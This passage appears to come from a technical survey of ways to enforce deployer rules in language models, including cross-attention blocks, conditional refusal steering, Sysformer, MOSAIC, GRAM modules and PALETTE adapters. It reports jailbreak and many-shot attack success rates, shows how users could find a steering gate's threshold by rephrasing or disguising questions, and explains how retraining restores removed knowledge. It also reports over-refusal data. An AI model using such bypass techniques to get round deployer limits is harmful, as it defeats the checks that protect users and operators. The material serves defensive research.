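Changing a trained rule also takes more work than changing a written one. Suppose the hospital decides that its assistant may now give the standard adult dose of paracetamol. Editing the system prompt takes a minute, but a model trained to withhold every dose may keep withholding this one, just as Agarwal's models left garlic out of other people's recipes. The hospital would need new examples, another training run, and new tests on both permitted and forbidden questions. Most of the effort would go into the examples and the testing, since the run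 itself can be short. Yunis and colleagues fine-tuned for only 256 steps.

Madan argues that ArGen avoids this because the hospital could edit the policy and have the change take effect within minutes. That would require software that checks the model's answers against the policy while patients use the model. Madan describes this software but did not build it. In the version Madan tested, the policy affects only the training reward, so a new rule would do nothing until the model had trained on it. With the software, the new rule would filter the model's answers, but the model itself would still follow the old rule.

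## Adding trained components and gates to a frozen model

Fine-tuning changes the model, so the deployer has to test it again. A deployer can instead freeze the model's existing weights and train a small addition that enforces the limit. Researchers have tried cross-attention blocks that give the model a separate route to the system prompt, a gate that turns on refusal when a question is off topic, a network that rewrites the system prompt for each question, and short sets of learned vectors that each carry one rule.

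Most of these additions make the model much better at refusing plainly worded requests. They have been less effective against adversarial prompts, and with two of them, whether the limit applies depends partly on what the user writes.

### What freezing keeps fixed

Suppose the hospital has spent months testing a model on questions about medicines. If it adds a component to the frozen model and dislikes the result, it can remove the component and get back exactly the model it tested. The component can be tiny, sometimes about 20,000 numbers added to a model with 8 billion weights. One copy of the model can also serve several assistants, each with its own component.

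Frozen weights do not freeze behaviour, however. Each layer reads the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, called hidden states, and adds something to each of them:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F_l\left(h^{(l)}\right)$$

Freezing fixes the weights inside F<sub>l</sub>, but h still depends on everything in the input, including the user's words. A model with the same frozen weights can therefore explain a medicine in one conversation and give its dose in another. Adversarial prompts that work on the original model do so by changing h.

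The model is also guaranteed to behave as tested only while the addition is off. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that a deployer adds to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. The vectors reliably changed how often adversarial prompts succeeded, and the effect grew with the size of the model. They interfered with the model's ability to refuse and also caused more false refusals. Removing the part of each vector that overlapped with refusal reduced the problem but did not fully restore the original safety. A deployer therefore has to repeat its safety tests with the addition on, even if the addition is not meant to affect safety.

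### A separate route to the system prompt

In an ordinary layer, each token collects information from the tokens before it through a step called self-attention. The token divides its attention among them in shares that add up to 1, so more attention to the user's text leaves less for the system prompt. If every token received an equal share, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention alongside a 900-token user message, but only 1% alongside a 9,900-token message. Real models do not spread their attention evenly, but a long message can still reduce the share that goes to the deployer's instructions.

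Li added blocks that use cross-attention, in which tokens collect information from the system prompt alone. Each block turns the hidden state h<sub>i</sub> of the current token into a query, which represents what the token is looking for. It turns the hidden state s<sub>j</sub> of each system-prompt token into a key, which the query is compared with, and a value, which is the information to pass on:

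$$q_i = W_Q h_i \qquad k_j = W_K s_j \qquad v_j = W_V s_j$$

The better a key matches the query, the larger its share of attention, a<sub>ij</sub>. With d for the length of the vectors,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \in \text{system}} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Suppose the system prompt had only two tokens, one from the rule about doses and one from a greeting, and a word in the user's question scored 2 against the first and 0 against the second. The shares would be e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and 12%. The block then adds the weighted values to the token's hidden state:

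$$h_i' = h_i + W_O \sum_{j \in \text{system}} a_{ij} v_j$$

The sum covers only the system prompt, so a longer user message cannot dilute it. Li sets the output weights W<sub>O</sub> to zero before training, so the blocks add nothing at first and the model behaves exactly as it did without them. Training then changes only the blocks.

The software must locate the start and end of the system prompt. Li's version scans the tokens for the special markers that surround it, and if it finds no system prompt, the blocks do nothing. A deployer can also supply the two positions directly, which saves a few milliseconds and avoids relying on markers in a stream that also contains the user's text.

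### Fifty thousand examples and ten placements

Li trained the blocks on 50,000 conversations. Li took 20,000 from OpenHermes, a general collection, choosing them to include as many different system prompts as possible. Another 20,000 came from Airoboros, where Li kept only conversations that had a system prompt. The last 10,000 came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about harmful and harmless answers. None of the three collections focuses mainly on users who try to override a deployer's instructions.

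The main experiment compared ten arrangements of the blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model with 28 layers. Each block has about 38 million weights, so not all of the additions were small.

| Position of the blocks | Number of blocks | Added weights, as % of the model |
|---|---|---|
| After every layer | 28 | 68 |
| After every other layer | 14 | 34 |
| Layers 1–11 | 11 | 27 |
| Layers 9–19 | 11 | 27 |
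| Layers 18–28 | 11 | 27 |
| Last half, every layer | 15 | 37 |
| Last half, every other layer | 8 | 20 |
| Last quarter | 8 | 20 |
| Last eighth | 5 | 12 |
| After the final layer | 1 | 2 |

Li tested instruction-following, resistance to attacks and general abilities. In one test, Li put a task in the system prompt and filled the user's message with essays, up to a total of 32,768 tokens, to see whether the model still followed the distant instruction. The security tests included attacks people had written for an online game, instructions hidden in the output of software tools, and many-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

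Placing the blocks later generally worked better and required fewer weights, but results varied considerably across tasks. Late blocks may work better because fewer ordinary layers follow them, so the user's text has less opportunity to override what they add. Li trained each arrangement only once, so some of the differences between placements could be due to chance.

The best arrangement overall was the five blocks near the end. They made the model 18–20% slower at reading a prompt and 12–13% slower at writing an answer. That slowdown is noticeable for a busy service, though far smaller than the one caused by CourtGuard's debate.

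### The blocks on a larger model

Li then added five late blocks to Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with two additions of the same size. One was LoRA, a common method that trains small corrections to the existing weights throughout the network. The other placed extra processing steps at the same five positions but gave them no access to the system prompt. If the blocks did better than these steps, the separate route was probably helping, not just the extra weights.

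The blocks beat both alternatives but often did worse than the original model. Many-shot attacks succeeded 25% of the time against the model with the blocks and 10% of the time against the original model. Adding the blocks therefore weakened the model's defence against these attacks, even though the original weights were unchanged.

The training data probably did more harm than the separate route did good. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 extensively to refuse harmful requests, and training on 50,000 mostly ordinary conversations could make any added component more compliant. All three additions were trained on the same data, which would explain why the blocks could perform better than the other two but worse than the original model. A deployer might get a better result by training on examples of users who try to override the system prompt, but Li did not test this.

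General abilities changed little, so a deployer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

### A gate that reads the question

Li's blocks are always on. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) adds a gate that switches the intervention on or off for each prompt. A refusal vector v pushes the model towards declining, and a condition vector c represents a type of request, such as a question about health.

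To find the refusal vector, the researchers paired each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical refusal openings and 100 typical helpful ones. They recorded the hidden states for the two groups and calculated the direction that best separates them. For the health vector, they compared 700 health requests with 3,500 of other kinds. The model's weights stay the same.

When a user sends a prompt, the software changes the hidden state as follows:

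$$h' = h + f\left(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\right) \cdot \alpha \cdot v$$

Here proj<sub>c</sub> h is the part of h that lies along the condition vector, and sim is the cosine of the angle between h and that part. The number α scales the refusal vector. The gate f is 1 when the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the scaled vector is either added in full or left out.

A search over the training examples picks the layer to read, the threshold, and whether the gate should open above or below it. For health questions on Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3, the search chose layer 4 and a similarity above 0.014. To build an assistant that refuses everything except health questions, the deployer reverses the comparison:

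$$f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) < \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The deployer does not need examples of every forbidden topic at this stage, because the gate refuses whatever does not look enough like health.

### A worked example with three numbers

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the first number stands for health, the second for tax and the third for refusal. The condition vector is c = (1, 0, 0) and the refusal vector is v = (0, 0, 1). The threshold is 0.4 and the strength α is 2. The example leaves out an adjustment that the researchers apply to the projection to make the gate more predictable.

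| Question | Hidden state h | Similarity | Gate | State after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is this medicine for? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| How do I fill in a tax return? | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.28 | 1 | (0.28, 0.96, 2) |
| The tax question inside a story about a clinic | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

For the plain tax question, the part of h along c is (0.28, 0, 0), and its cosine similarity with h is 0.28. This is below the 0.4 threshold, so the gate adds 2 × (0, 0, 1) and the model declines. Adding the story about a clinic raises the similarity to 0.60, so the model answers the same tax question. With a threshold of 0.7, the model would refuse the disguised question, but it would also refuse any genuine health question that scored below 0.7.

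This gate enforces a topic limit and does nothing about doses, since a request for a dose is plainly about health. The hospital could add a second condition vector for such requests and refuse when either condition holds:

$$f = 1 \quad \text{if } \text{sim}_{\text{health}} < \theta_{\text{health}} \;\text{ or }\; \text{sim}_{\text{dose}} > \theta_{\text{dose}}$$

Even then, the software checks the conditions only once, before the model writes its first token, so the gate would miss a dose that appears in the answer to an innocent question.

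### Refusal rates with and without the gate

In the main test, which classified requests by harm rather than topic, Lee and colleagues gave seven models 450 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. They compared each original model with a version that always added the refusal vector and a version that used the gate. The table gives refusal rates as percentages.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, gated | Harmless, original | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, gated |
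|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

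Steering every prompt makes the models refuse 85% of harmless requests on average. With the gate, that average falls to under 4%, and the models still refuse 84% of harmful requests, compared with 44% originally.

The counts probably overstate the refusals of harmful requests. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "violence", "harm" and "illegal". A reply that complied with a request about violence could easily contain one of those words. The researchers applied the same rule to every version of each model, so the improvement from the gate is more certain than the exact rates.

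In a separate experiment, the researchers limited models to a single field, such as health or legal opinions. The gate also refused kinds of request missing from its training examples, including gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted field was very different from the others. For example, a model limited to hate speech, a test category, refused other requests more reliably than one limited to legal opinions. The hospital should therefore expect more trouble refusing questions about veterinary medicines than questions about tax. In most fields, the gate did better than a system prompt that named the permitted topic. However, when Lei and colleagues tried steering on OffTopicEval, it barely reduced violations on disguised questions.

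The deployer also has to tune the gate separately for each model. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, while the harm condition on Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6.

### The gate under adversarial prompts

Lee and colleagues used no adversarial prompts. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the gate on 100 harmful questions, each disguised with seven kinds of attack, such as role-play and ciphers. The table gives the average share of attacks each model withstood and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

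| Model | Attacks withstood, original | Attacks withstood, gated | Maths, original | Maths, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 80.6% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 67.3% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 73.0% | 79% | 0% |

The gate's effect varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With the gate, Qwen2.5 7B withstood every attack that rewrote the request as a different kind of task, compared with 4% without it. Against one role-play attack, the model withstood 25% of attempts with or without the gate. Someone who tried several kinds of attack would soon find one that worked.

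The gated models also failed every maths problem. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious requests. Lee and colleagues had tested everyday instructions and found few false refusals. A gate can therefore appear accurate on one set of permitted requests and block another completely. Sheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the gate as carefully as its inventors would have, but the maths result is too extreme to ignore. A hospital should include calculations, such as converting units, in its own permitted questions.

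Their rival method, AlphaSteer, has no threshold. It multiplies the hidden state by a trained matrix Δ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The number λ scales the push. The researchers choose the matrix so that Δh is close to zero for examples of permitted requests and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. In the same tests, the models withstood 92% to 98% of attacks on average, and their maths accuracy stayed within three points of the original. These results are a clear improvement, but the user's words still determine h and therefore how strong the push is. The tests also covered only general harm, not a deployer's own limits.

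### Sysformer: rewriting the system prompt for each question

*Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changes the system prompt instead of the hidden states. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sysformer, a small trained network placed in front of the frozen model, uses the embeddings of the system prompt and the user's prompt to produce a new version of the system prompt for each request. The new version has the same length as the original but need not correspond to readable words.

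Training rewards refusals of harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. An optional penalty keeps the new system prompt close to the deployer's original. Without it, the network could improve safety by dropping the rest of the deployer's instructions.

On plain requests, Sysformer reduced whichever error a model made more often. Zephyr 7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 33% to 93%, but its refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 7% to 17%. Llama 2 7B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 70% to 7%, but its refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 100% to 90%. These tests used only 30 requests of each kind. Llama 3.1 8B refused one harmless request in 30, a rate of 3%, but the true rate could be as high as 17% by the Wilson formula.

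Across 16 kinds of adversarial prompt, models with the first version of Sysformer refused about as often as they did without it. The researchers then added examples of six kinds to the training data, and refusals rose sharply. They write that most models learned to refuse almost all such prompts, even of kinds that were missing from training. But in their wider test on 22 unfamiliar kinds of attack, the average refusal rate was 48% for Zephyr, 53% for Phi-3.5, 67% for Llama 2 and 73% for Mistral.

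Those rates are close to the ones for the six familiar kinds, so the network's training carried over to new attacks. But between a quarter and a half of the attacks still went unrefused.

### MOSAIC: a few learned vectors for each rule

A hospital may want one set of rules for the public and another for nurses. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores each rule in a few vectors, which are used in the input like words but are learned in training rather than taken from a vocabulary. The deployer's software turns a rule on by placing its vectors in front of the user's text, and off by leaving them out. With five vectors per rule, Llama 3.1 8B needs 20,480 new numbers for each rule.

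For forbidden requests, training makes a fixed refusal more probable. For permitted ones, it teaches the model to answer as if the vectors were absent. The error for a permitted request x includes

$$L = \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ctrl}}(\cdot \mid z_S, x)\right)$$

where p<sub>base</sub> gives the frozen model's own probabilities for the next token and p<sub>ctrl</sub> gives its probabilities with the active vectors z<sub>S</sub> in front. KL measures the difference between the two and is zero when they match. If the model alone is 80% likely to begin with one word and 20% with another, and the vectors change this to 50% each, the error is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. This penalises small drifts towards refusal that a simple label of "answer" or "refuse" would miss.

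The test rules covered five subjects that a deployer might want to keep from children: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. The researchers chose requests that ordinary models answer, so the test measured the extra limits rather than existing safety training. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with one to four rules active at once. Each cell shows the percentage of forbidden requests refused, followed by the percentage of other requests wrongly refused.

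| Active rules | Written instruction | Fine-tuning | MOSAIC, five vectors per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 / 10.2 | 99.4 / 7.3 | 99.8 / 4.3 |
| 2 | 62.0 / 13.6 | 99.5 / 6.6 | 99.8 / 4.3 |
| 3 | 51.7 / 11.2 | 98.3 / 6.3 | 100.0 / 2.0 |
| 4 | 44.5 / 13.9 | 98.9 / 6.1 | 100.0 / 1.8 |

The written instruction became much less reliable as the number of rules grew, which matters because few deployers have only one. MOSAIC kept its refusal rate because the researchers trained the vectors in combination. When they trained each rule's vectors separately and used them together, refusals fell to around 50% with two rules and 33% with three, probably because one set of vectors overpowered the others.

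Peng and colleagues also added new rules later while keeping the old vectors fixed. The refusal rate stayed above 99% and the false refusal rate below 5%. Changing a rule is therefore much easier than with a fine-tuned model, although the hospital would still need examples, and the researchers used several hundred requests for each subject.

The same process produced the training and test requests, which makes near-perfect scores easier to reach. The researchers tested no adversarial prompts, so the table provides little evidence of how the system would handle a teenager who disguises a betting question as maths homework.

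### Whether the user's text can reach the gate

In the Utah pilot, a persuasive user could not change the drug list because the software did not use the conversation as input. The table shows whether a user's messages can influence each of the four additions.

| Addition | What decides whether the limit applies | Can the user's text influence that decision? | Adversarial prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
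| Cross-attention blocks | Nothing, because the blocks are always on | No, but it influences what the blocks do | Yes, with mixed results |
| Conditional steering | The similarity between the prompt's hidden state and a stored vector | Yes | Only in later work by Sheng and colleagues |
| Sysformer | A network that reads the user's prompt | Yes | Yes, 28 kinds |
| MOSAIC | The deployer's software | No, if it relies on a login | No |

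Conditional steering is the most exposed of these methods because its gate is either open or closed, and the user can tell which from the reply. A user can search for the threshold by rephrasing a refused question until the model answers. If the hospital uses an openly published model, an attacker could speed up the search by downloading a copy and building a similar condition vector. Lee and colleagues say most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

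Sysformer makes the internal representation of the system prompt depend on the user's prompt. In an ordinary model, the system prompt comes first and its representation does not depend on what the user types later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this change could create new vulnerabilities. They think attacks that exploit them would be hard to design because the network works on embeddings and not on the meaning of an argument, but they did not test this.

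Li's blocks avoid that problem by taking their keys and values from the system prompt alone, so the user's later text cannot change them. The user's text still forms the queries, so it affects which part of the system prompt gets the most attention. It also still passes through all the original layers.

MOSAIC has the safest switch, because a user who claims to be a nurse cannot remove the public rules if the hospital's software adds them to every conversation that lacks a staff login. But the switch only determines which vectors are in the input. The frozen network still determines whether the model refuses, and it processes those vectors together with the user's text. A secure switch would protect more if it controlled the knowledge itself, as it does in models trained in separate modules from the start.

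## GRAM: knowledge modules switched off for users without access

Roland and colleagues published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in July 2026. The method trains a model so that an operator can switch off the model's knowledge of a chosen subject. In their tests, switching off a subject's module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject. An operator can use GRAM to keep advanced virology from the public, but not to enforce the hospital's rule about doses.

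### A credential check when the module activates

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed making access to specialist modules depend on users' credentials. The proposal addresses questions that are harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might both ask which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. A system that judges only the text has to answer both or refuse both. An attacker can also split an obviously harmful request into several questions of this kind.

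Asking users to explain themselves doesn't help, because anyone can type a false explanation. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from an employer. The check would work like this:

1. The user asks a question and the model begins to answer.
2. If the answer needs virology, a gate inside the model activates a small virology module.
3. Software outside the model detects the activation and looks up the user's credentials.
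4. If the user has access to virology, the answer continues. Otherwise, the software stops it.

Users would need no credentials for most subjects, but access to advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require a verified work address and confirmation from the user's institution.

A user's wording can't affect the software that looks up credentials, but it can affect the gate, which is a trained part of the model. If the model answered a disguised question from its general knowledge, the gate might stay closed, and the software would then never check the user's credentials. Wybitul ran no experiments and lists missed activations and false alarms among the open problems. GRAM avoids this weakness because the operator sets the switches before the model reads the question.

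### Which weights learn from which text

GRAM relies on gradient routing, a technique from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues' *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient for every weight and then adjusts all the weights. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on the current text. Gradient routing sets some of these gradients to zero, so the text changes only the weights the developer has chosen.

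In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Pictures of 0 to 4 trained half of the numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 trained the other half. A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits but not 0 to 4.

GRAM applies the technique to a language model from the start of its training. Each layer of an ordinary model contains a large block of weights that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places several much smaller modules beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

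$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here h<sub>in</sub> is the hidden state that enters the layer, E<sub>i</sub> is the core or one of the modules, and m<sub>i</sub> is its switch, which is 0 or 1. The core's switch, m<sub>1</sub>, is always 1. Suppose the core's output is (2, 1) and the virology module's is (0.5, −1). If virology is the only module switched on, the layer's output is (2.5, 0). If it is also off, the output is (2, 1), and the virology module has no effect on anything that follows.

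Each batch of training text has a subject label. The label determines which parts of the model process the batch and which parts learn from it.

| Batch | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, sometimes with one module chosen at random | All the parts that processed it |
| Virology papers | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core only some of the time |
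| Text without a label | The core and every module | All of them |

Including a random module in some general batches trains the core to work well with modules on or off. The core also needs to process the virology papers, because the virology module is far too small to learn both English and virology.

Anthropic's research summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes a simpler version of the training, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the main experiments, the core also learned from 30% to 50% of the specialist batches, so some specialist knowledge ends up in weights that can't be switched off.

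### A switch outside the model

Many large models already have separable parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several blocks called experts, and a small trained network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The router chooses based on the hidden state, which depends on what the user wrote. Nothing in training encourages it to collect all the virology in one expert.

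GRAM has no router. The operator's software can set the switches based on the user's login, so nothing the user types can change them, as with Utah's drug list. An attacker's best option is then to steal a virologist's login, which is a familiar security problem.

A router and an outside switch can also work together. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, added a private group of experts to a finished model. Software uses the login to choose the public or private group, and the router then picks experts within that group. If the authorisation is missing or malformed, the software chooses the public group. In 64 test scenarios, which included users imitating a privileged role, the software denied access 96 times and no private expert ran.

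Huang and Singh also put an ordinary LoRA adapter, the kind of small addition Li used for comparison, behind a similar switch. The adapter still ran 1,225 times when the switch should have turned it off, so operators should record which parts run instead of trusting the setting.

Even if the switch works perfectly, the public version may still have the restricted ability. On one of Huang and Singh's tests of software tool use, the private experts succeeded in 72.0% of cases and the public experts in 50.7%.

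### What a compute ratio of 0.61 means

Roland and colleagues measured what each version of their model knew by how well it predicted text. The average prediction error, called the loss, falls quickly at first and then more slowly as training proceeds, so the same difference in loss can represent a little training or a lot. To make results comparable, the researchers converted each loss into a compute ratio.

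They first trained an ordinary model on all the data and fitted a curve, L(s), to its loss after s steps of training. Running the curve backwards gives L<sup>−1</sup>(ℓ), the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach a loss of ℓ. The compute ratio of another model with loss ℓ is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where ℓ<sub>ordinary</sub> is the ordinary model's loss at the end of its training. A ratio of 1 means that the two models predict the text equally well.

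In the experiment with children's stories, GRAM with its deadline module off predicted stories about a deadline as well as the ordinary model did after 61% of its training (a compute ratio of 0.61). Switching the module off therefore removed only part of GRAM's ability to predict these stories.

A separate model, trained with deadline stories filtered out, scored 0.65, because most of the words in such a story are ordinary English. A ratio of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 61% of its knowledge of deadlines. No method could bring the ratio close to zero without damaging the model's English, so the filtered model is a better baseline than zero.

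A ratio well below 1 can also correspond to a small difference in loss. If the loss fell in proportion to s<sup>−0.1</sup>, an exponent chosen for illustration, a model that stopped after 61% of its training would have a loss about 5% higher than if it had finished (0.61<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 1.05).

### Children's stories with four removable topics

The story experiment used about 2 million short stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics formed the general data. The model had only 26 million weights.

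The researchers compared GRAM with five other methods, three of which appear in the table below. The most thorough was filtering, which trains a separate model for each combination of topics and leaves out the unwanted stories. Another method trains a model on general stories, then adds a removable adapter for each topic. The third, a form of unlearning, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics.

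The table gives average compute ratios. The last column shows the ratios after the researchers tried to restore the removed topics by retraining each model on a small sample of stories about them.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
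| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure. The deadline result of 0.61 was one of the better ones, since the average for removed topics was 0.77. Adapters removed more but did worse on general stories. Unlearning mostly hid the topics, since a little retraining brought them back almost completely.

A developer choosing how much the core learns from specialist batches has to trade cleaner removal against better specialist performance. When the core learned from all of these batches instead of none, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics kept and from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics removed.

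The models' stories show the effect of removal more clearly than the ratios do. In one, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The second story was as fluent as the first, with no interruption or notice that the model lacked the knowledge.

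### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights. Its general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each field had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

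With a module off, the model predicted text in the module's field about as poorly as a model trained without it, while its performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. With the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. In sample sentences, switching off a module mainly increased errors on specialist words, such as "viral" and "latency" in virology or "fission" in nuclear physics, and the model still predicted the grammar around them well.

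The researchers removed Lisp from the general code, but they don't describe removing virology from the web pages. The core therefore probably learned some textbook virology, while the module learned mostly from research papers. That may be acceptable for a developer who wants to restrict advanced knowledge, but it would not satisfy one who wants the public version to know no virology at all.

### Retraining and missing labels

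Someone who holds the weights could try to restore a missing field by training the model on it. In the 800-million-weight test, the researchers did this with about half a million tokens from each removed field, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but retraining mostly reversed unlearning. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

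This test matters for openly published models, which anyone can retrain. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the model, since anyone who downloaded them could switch them on. Chat users can't retrain a model, so for them what matters is how much knowledge remains in the core.

GRAM's advantage was clearest when labels were missing. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, the researchers removed the labels from half the data. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so the core learned from any virology in it. Their average compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99.

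The researchers' explanation is that once labelled papers have turned a module into the virology module, it also does most of the learning from similar unlabelled papers. Cloud and colleagues had seen a related effect when they let the word "California" train only one number in a model's hidden state. The model came to associate "Oregon" and "Sacramento" with that number too.

In real data, however, labels may be missing systematically. A classifier might recognise virology in medical journals but overlook it in veterinary ones, so the module would receive few labelled examples of veterinary virology. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a question for future research.

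### Larger models and the fivefold saving

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with the virology module on and the others off. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, those lacking knowledge of a field fell further behind the ordinary model in that field, and retraining restored less of the missing knowledge.

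This encouraging trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed fields than the smaller ones. The retraining attack also became relatively weaker as the models grew, because the researchers always used about half a million tokens, which was about 22% of a field's training data for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. They trained the two largest sizes only once, so they could not measure how much those results would vary.

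GRAM's main practical advantage over filtering is that it needs fewer training runs. Filtering would take five runs to produce five versions of a model, one with no specialist fields and four with one field each. GRAM produces all five in one run, which is the fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report. Four switches allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the saving would be larger for a developer who needed them all.

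Adapters took about as many resources to train as GRAM, but they did not combine as well. With all four adapters on, the model did worse in every field than with only the virology adapter on, while GRAM's performance on virology didn't change. This would matter to a hospital whose staff need access to several specialist fields at once.

The hospital could not add GRAM to a model it already uses, because the developer has to choose the fields before training begins. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. The researchers tested only how well the models predict text, and had not trained them to follow instructions, as a chatbot's developer would. That training might weaken the separation between the modules. None of the tests used adversarial prompts.

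### PALETTE: lifting refusals for authorised users

A cheaper way to give users different access is to leave the knowledge in the model and change what it refuses. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished model that refuses sensitive questions from everyone. After checking a user's credentials, the provider loads a small adapter that lifts the refusals in one field.

To make the adapter, the researchers find a refusal direction r in the model's hidden states, similar to the refusal vector that Lee and colleagues used. They then train one layer to turn its usual output h into

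$$h_{\text{target}} = h - y \lambda r$$

where λ sets the strength of the change. For requests in the authorised field, y is 1, so the hidden state moves away from refusal. For all other requests y is 0, so the layer learns to leave its output unchanged. Training takes a few minutes on a single graphics card.

Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous questions in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Each cell gives the percentage of questions the model refused, then the percentage it answered correctly.

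| Authorised field | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 / 2 | 93.3 / 5 | 98.0 / 1 |
| Chemistry | 7.2 / 51 | 75.2 / 18 | 98.7 / 1 |
| Biology | 87.7 / 7 | 10.1 / 66 | 97.5 / 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5 / 4 | 85.4 / 11 | 2.9 / 45 |

Each adapter gave users access to its own field, but some access leaked into other fields. A user with access to chemistry could also get correct answers to 18% of the biology questions, up from 5%. The cybersecurity adapter lowered the model's refusal rate on general harmful requests from 99.3% to 85.2%.

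Combining adapters can increase the leakage. In a separate test, the model refused over 90% of requests for hate speech when it had an adapter for either disinformation or sexual content, but only 69% when it had both.

The more basic difference from GRAM is that, under PALETTE, the model available to users without access still has all the knowledge, and only its ordinary refusal training keeps it from revealing that knowledge. An adversarial prompt that defeats those refusals would work without any adapter. Tan and colleagues assume the provider has already verified the user, and warn against using PALETTE as a safety mechanism on its own.

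PALETTE might still suit the hospital's dose rule better than GRAM, because the public assistant and the nurses' assistant need much the same knowledge of medicines, but only the nurses' assistant may state a dose. If the hospital had a model that reliably withheld doses, an adapter could lift that limit for nurses, but it would not make the public version more reliable.

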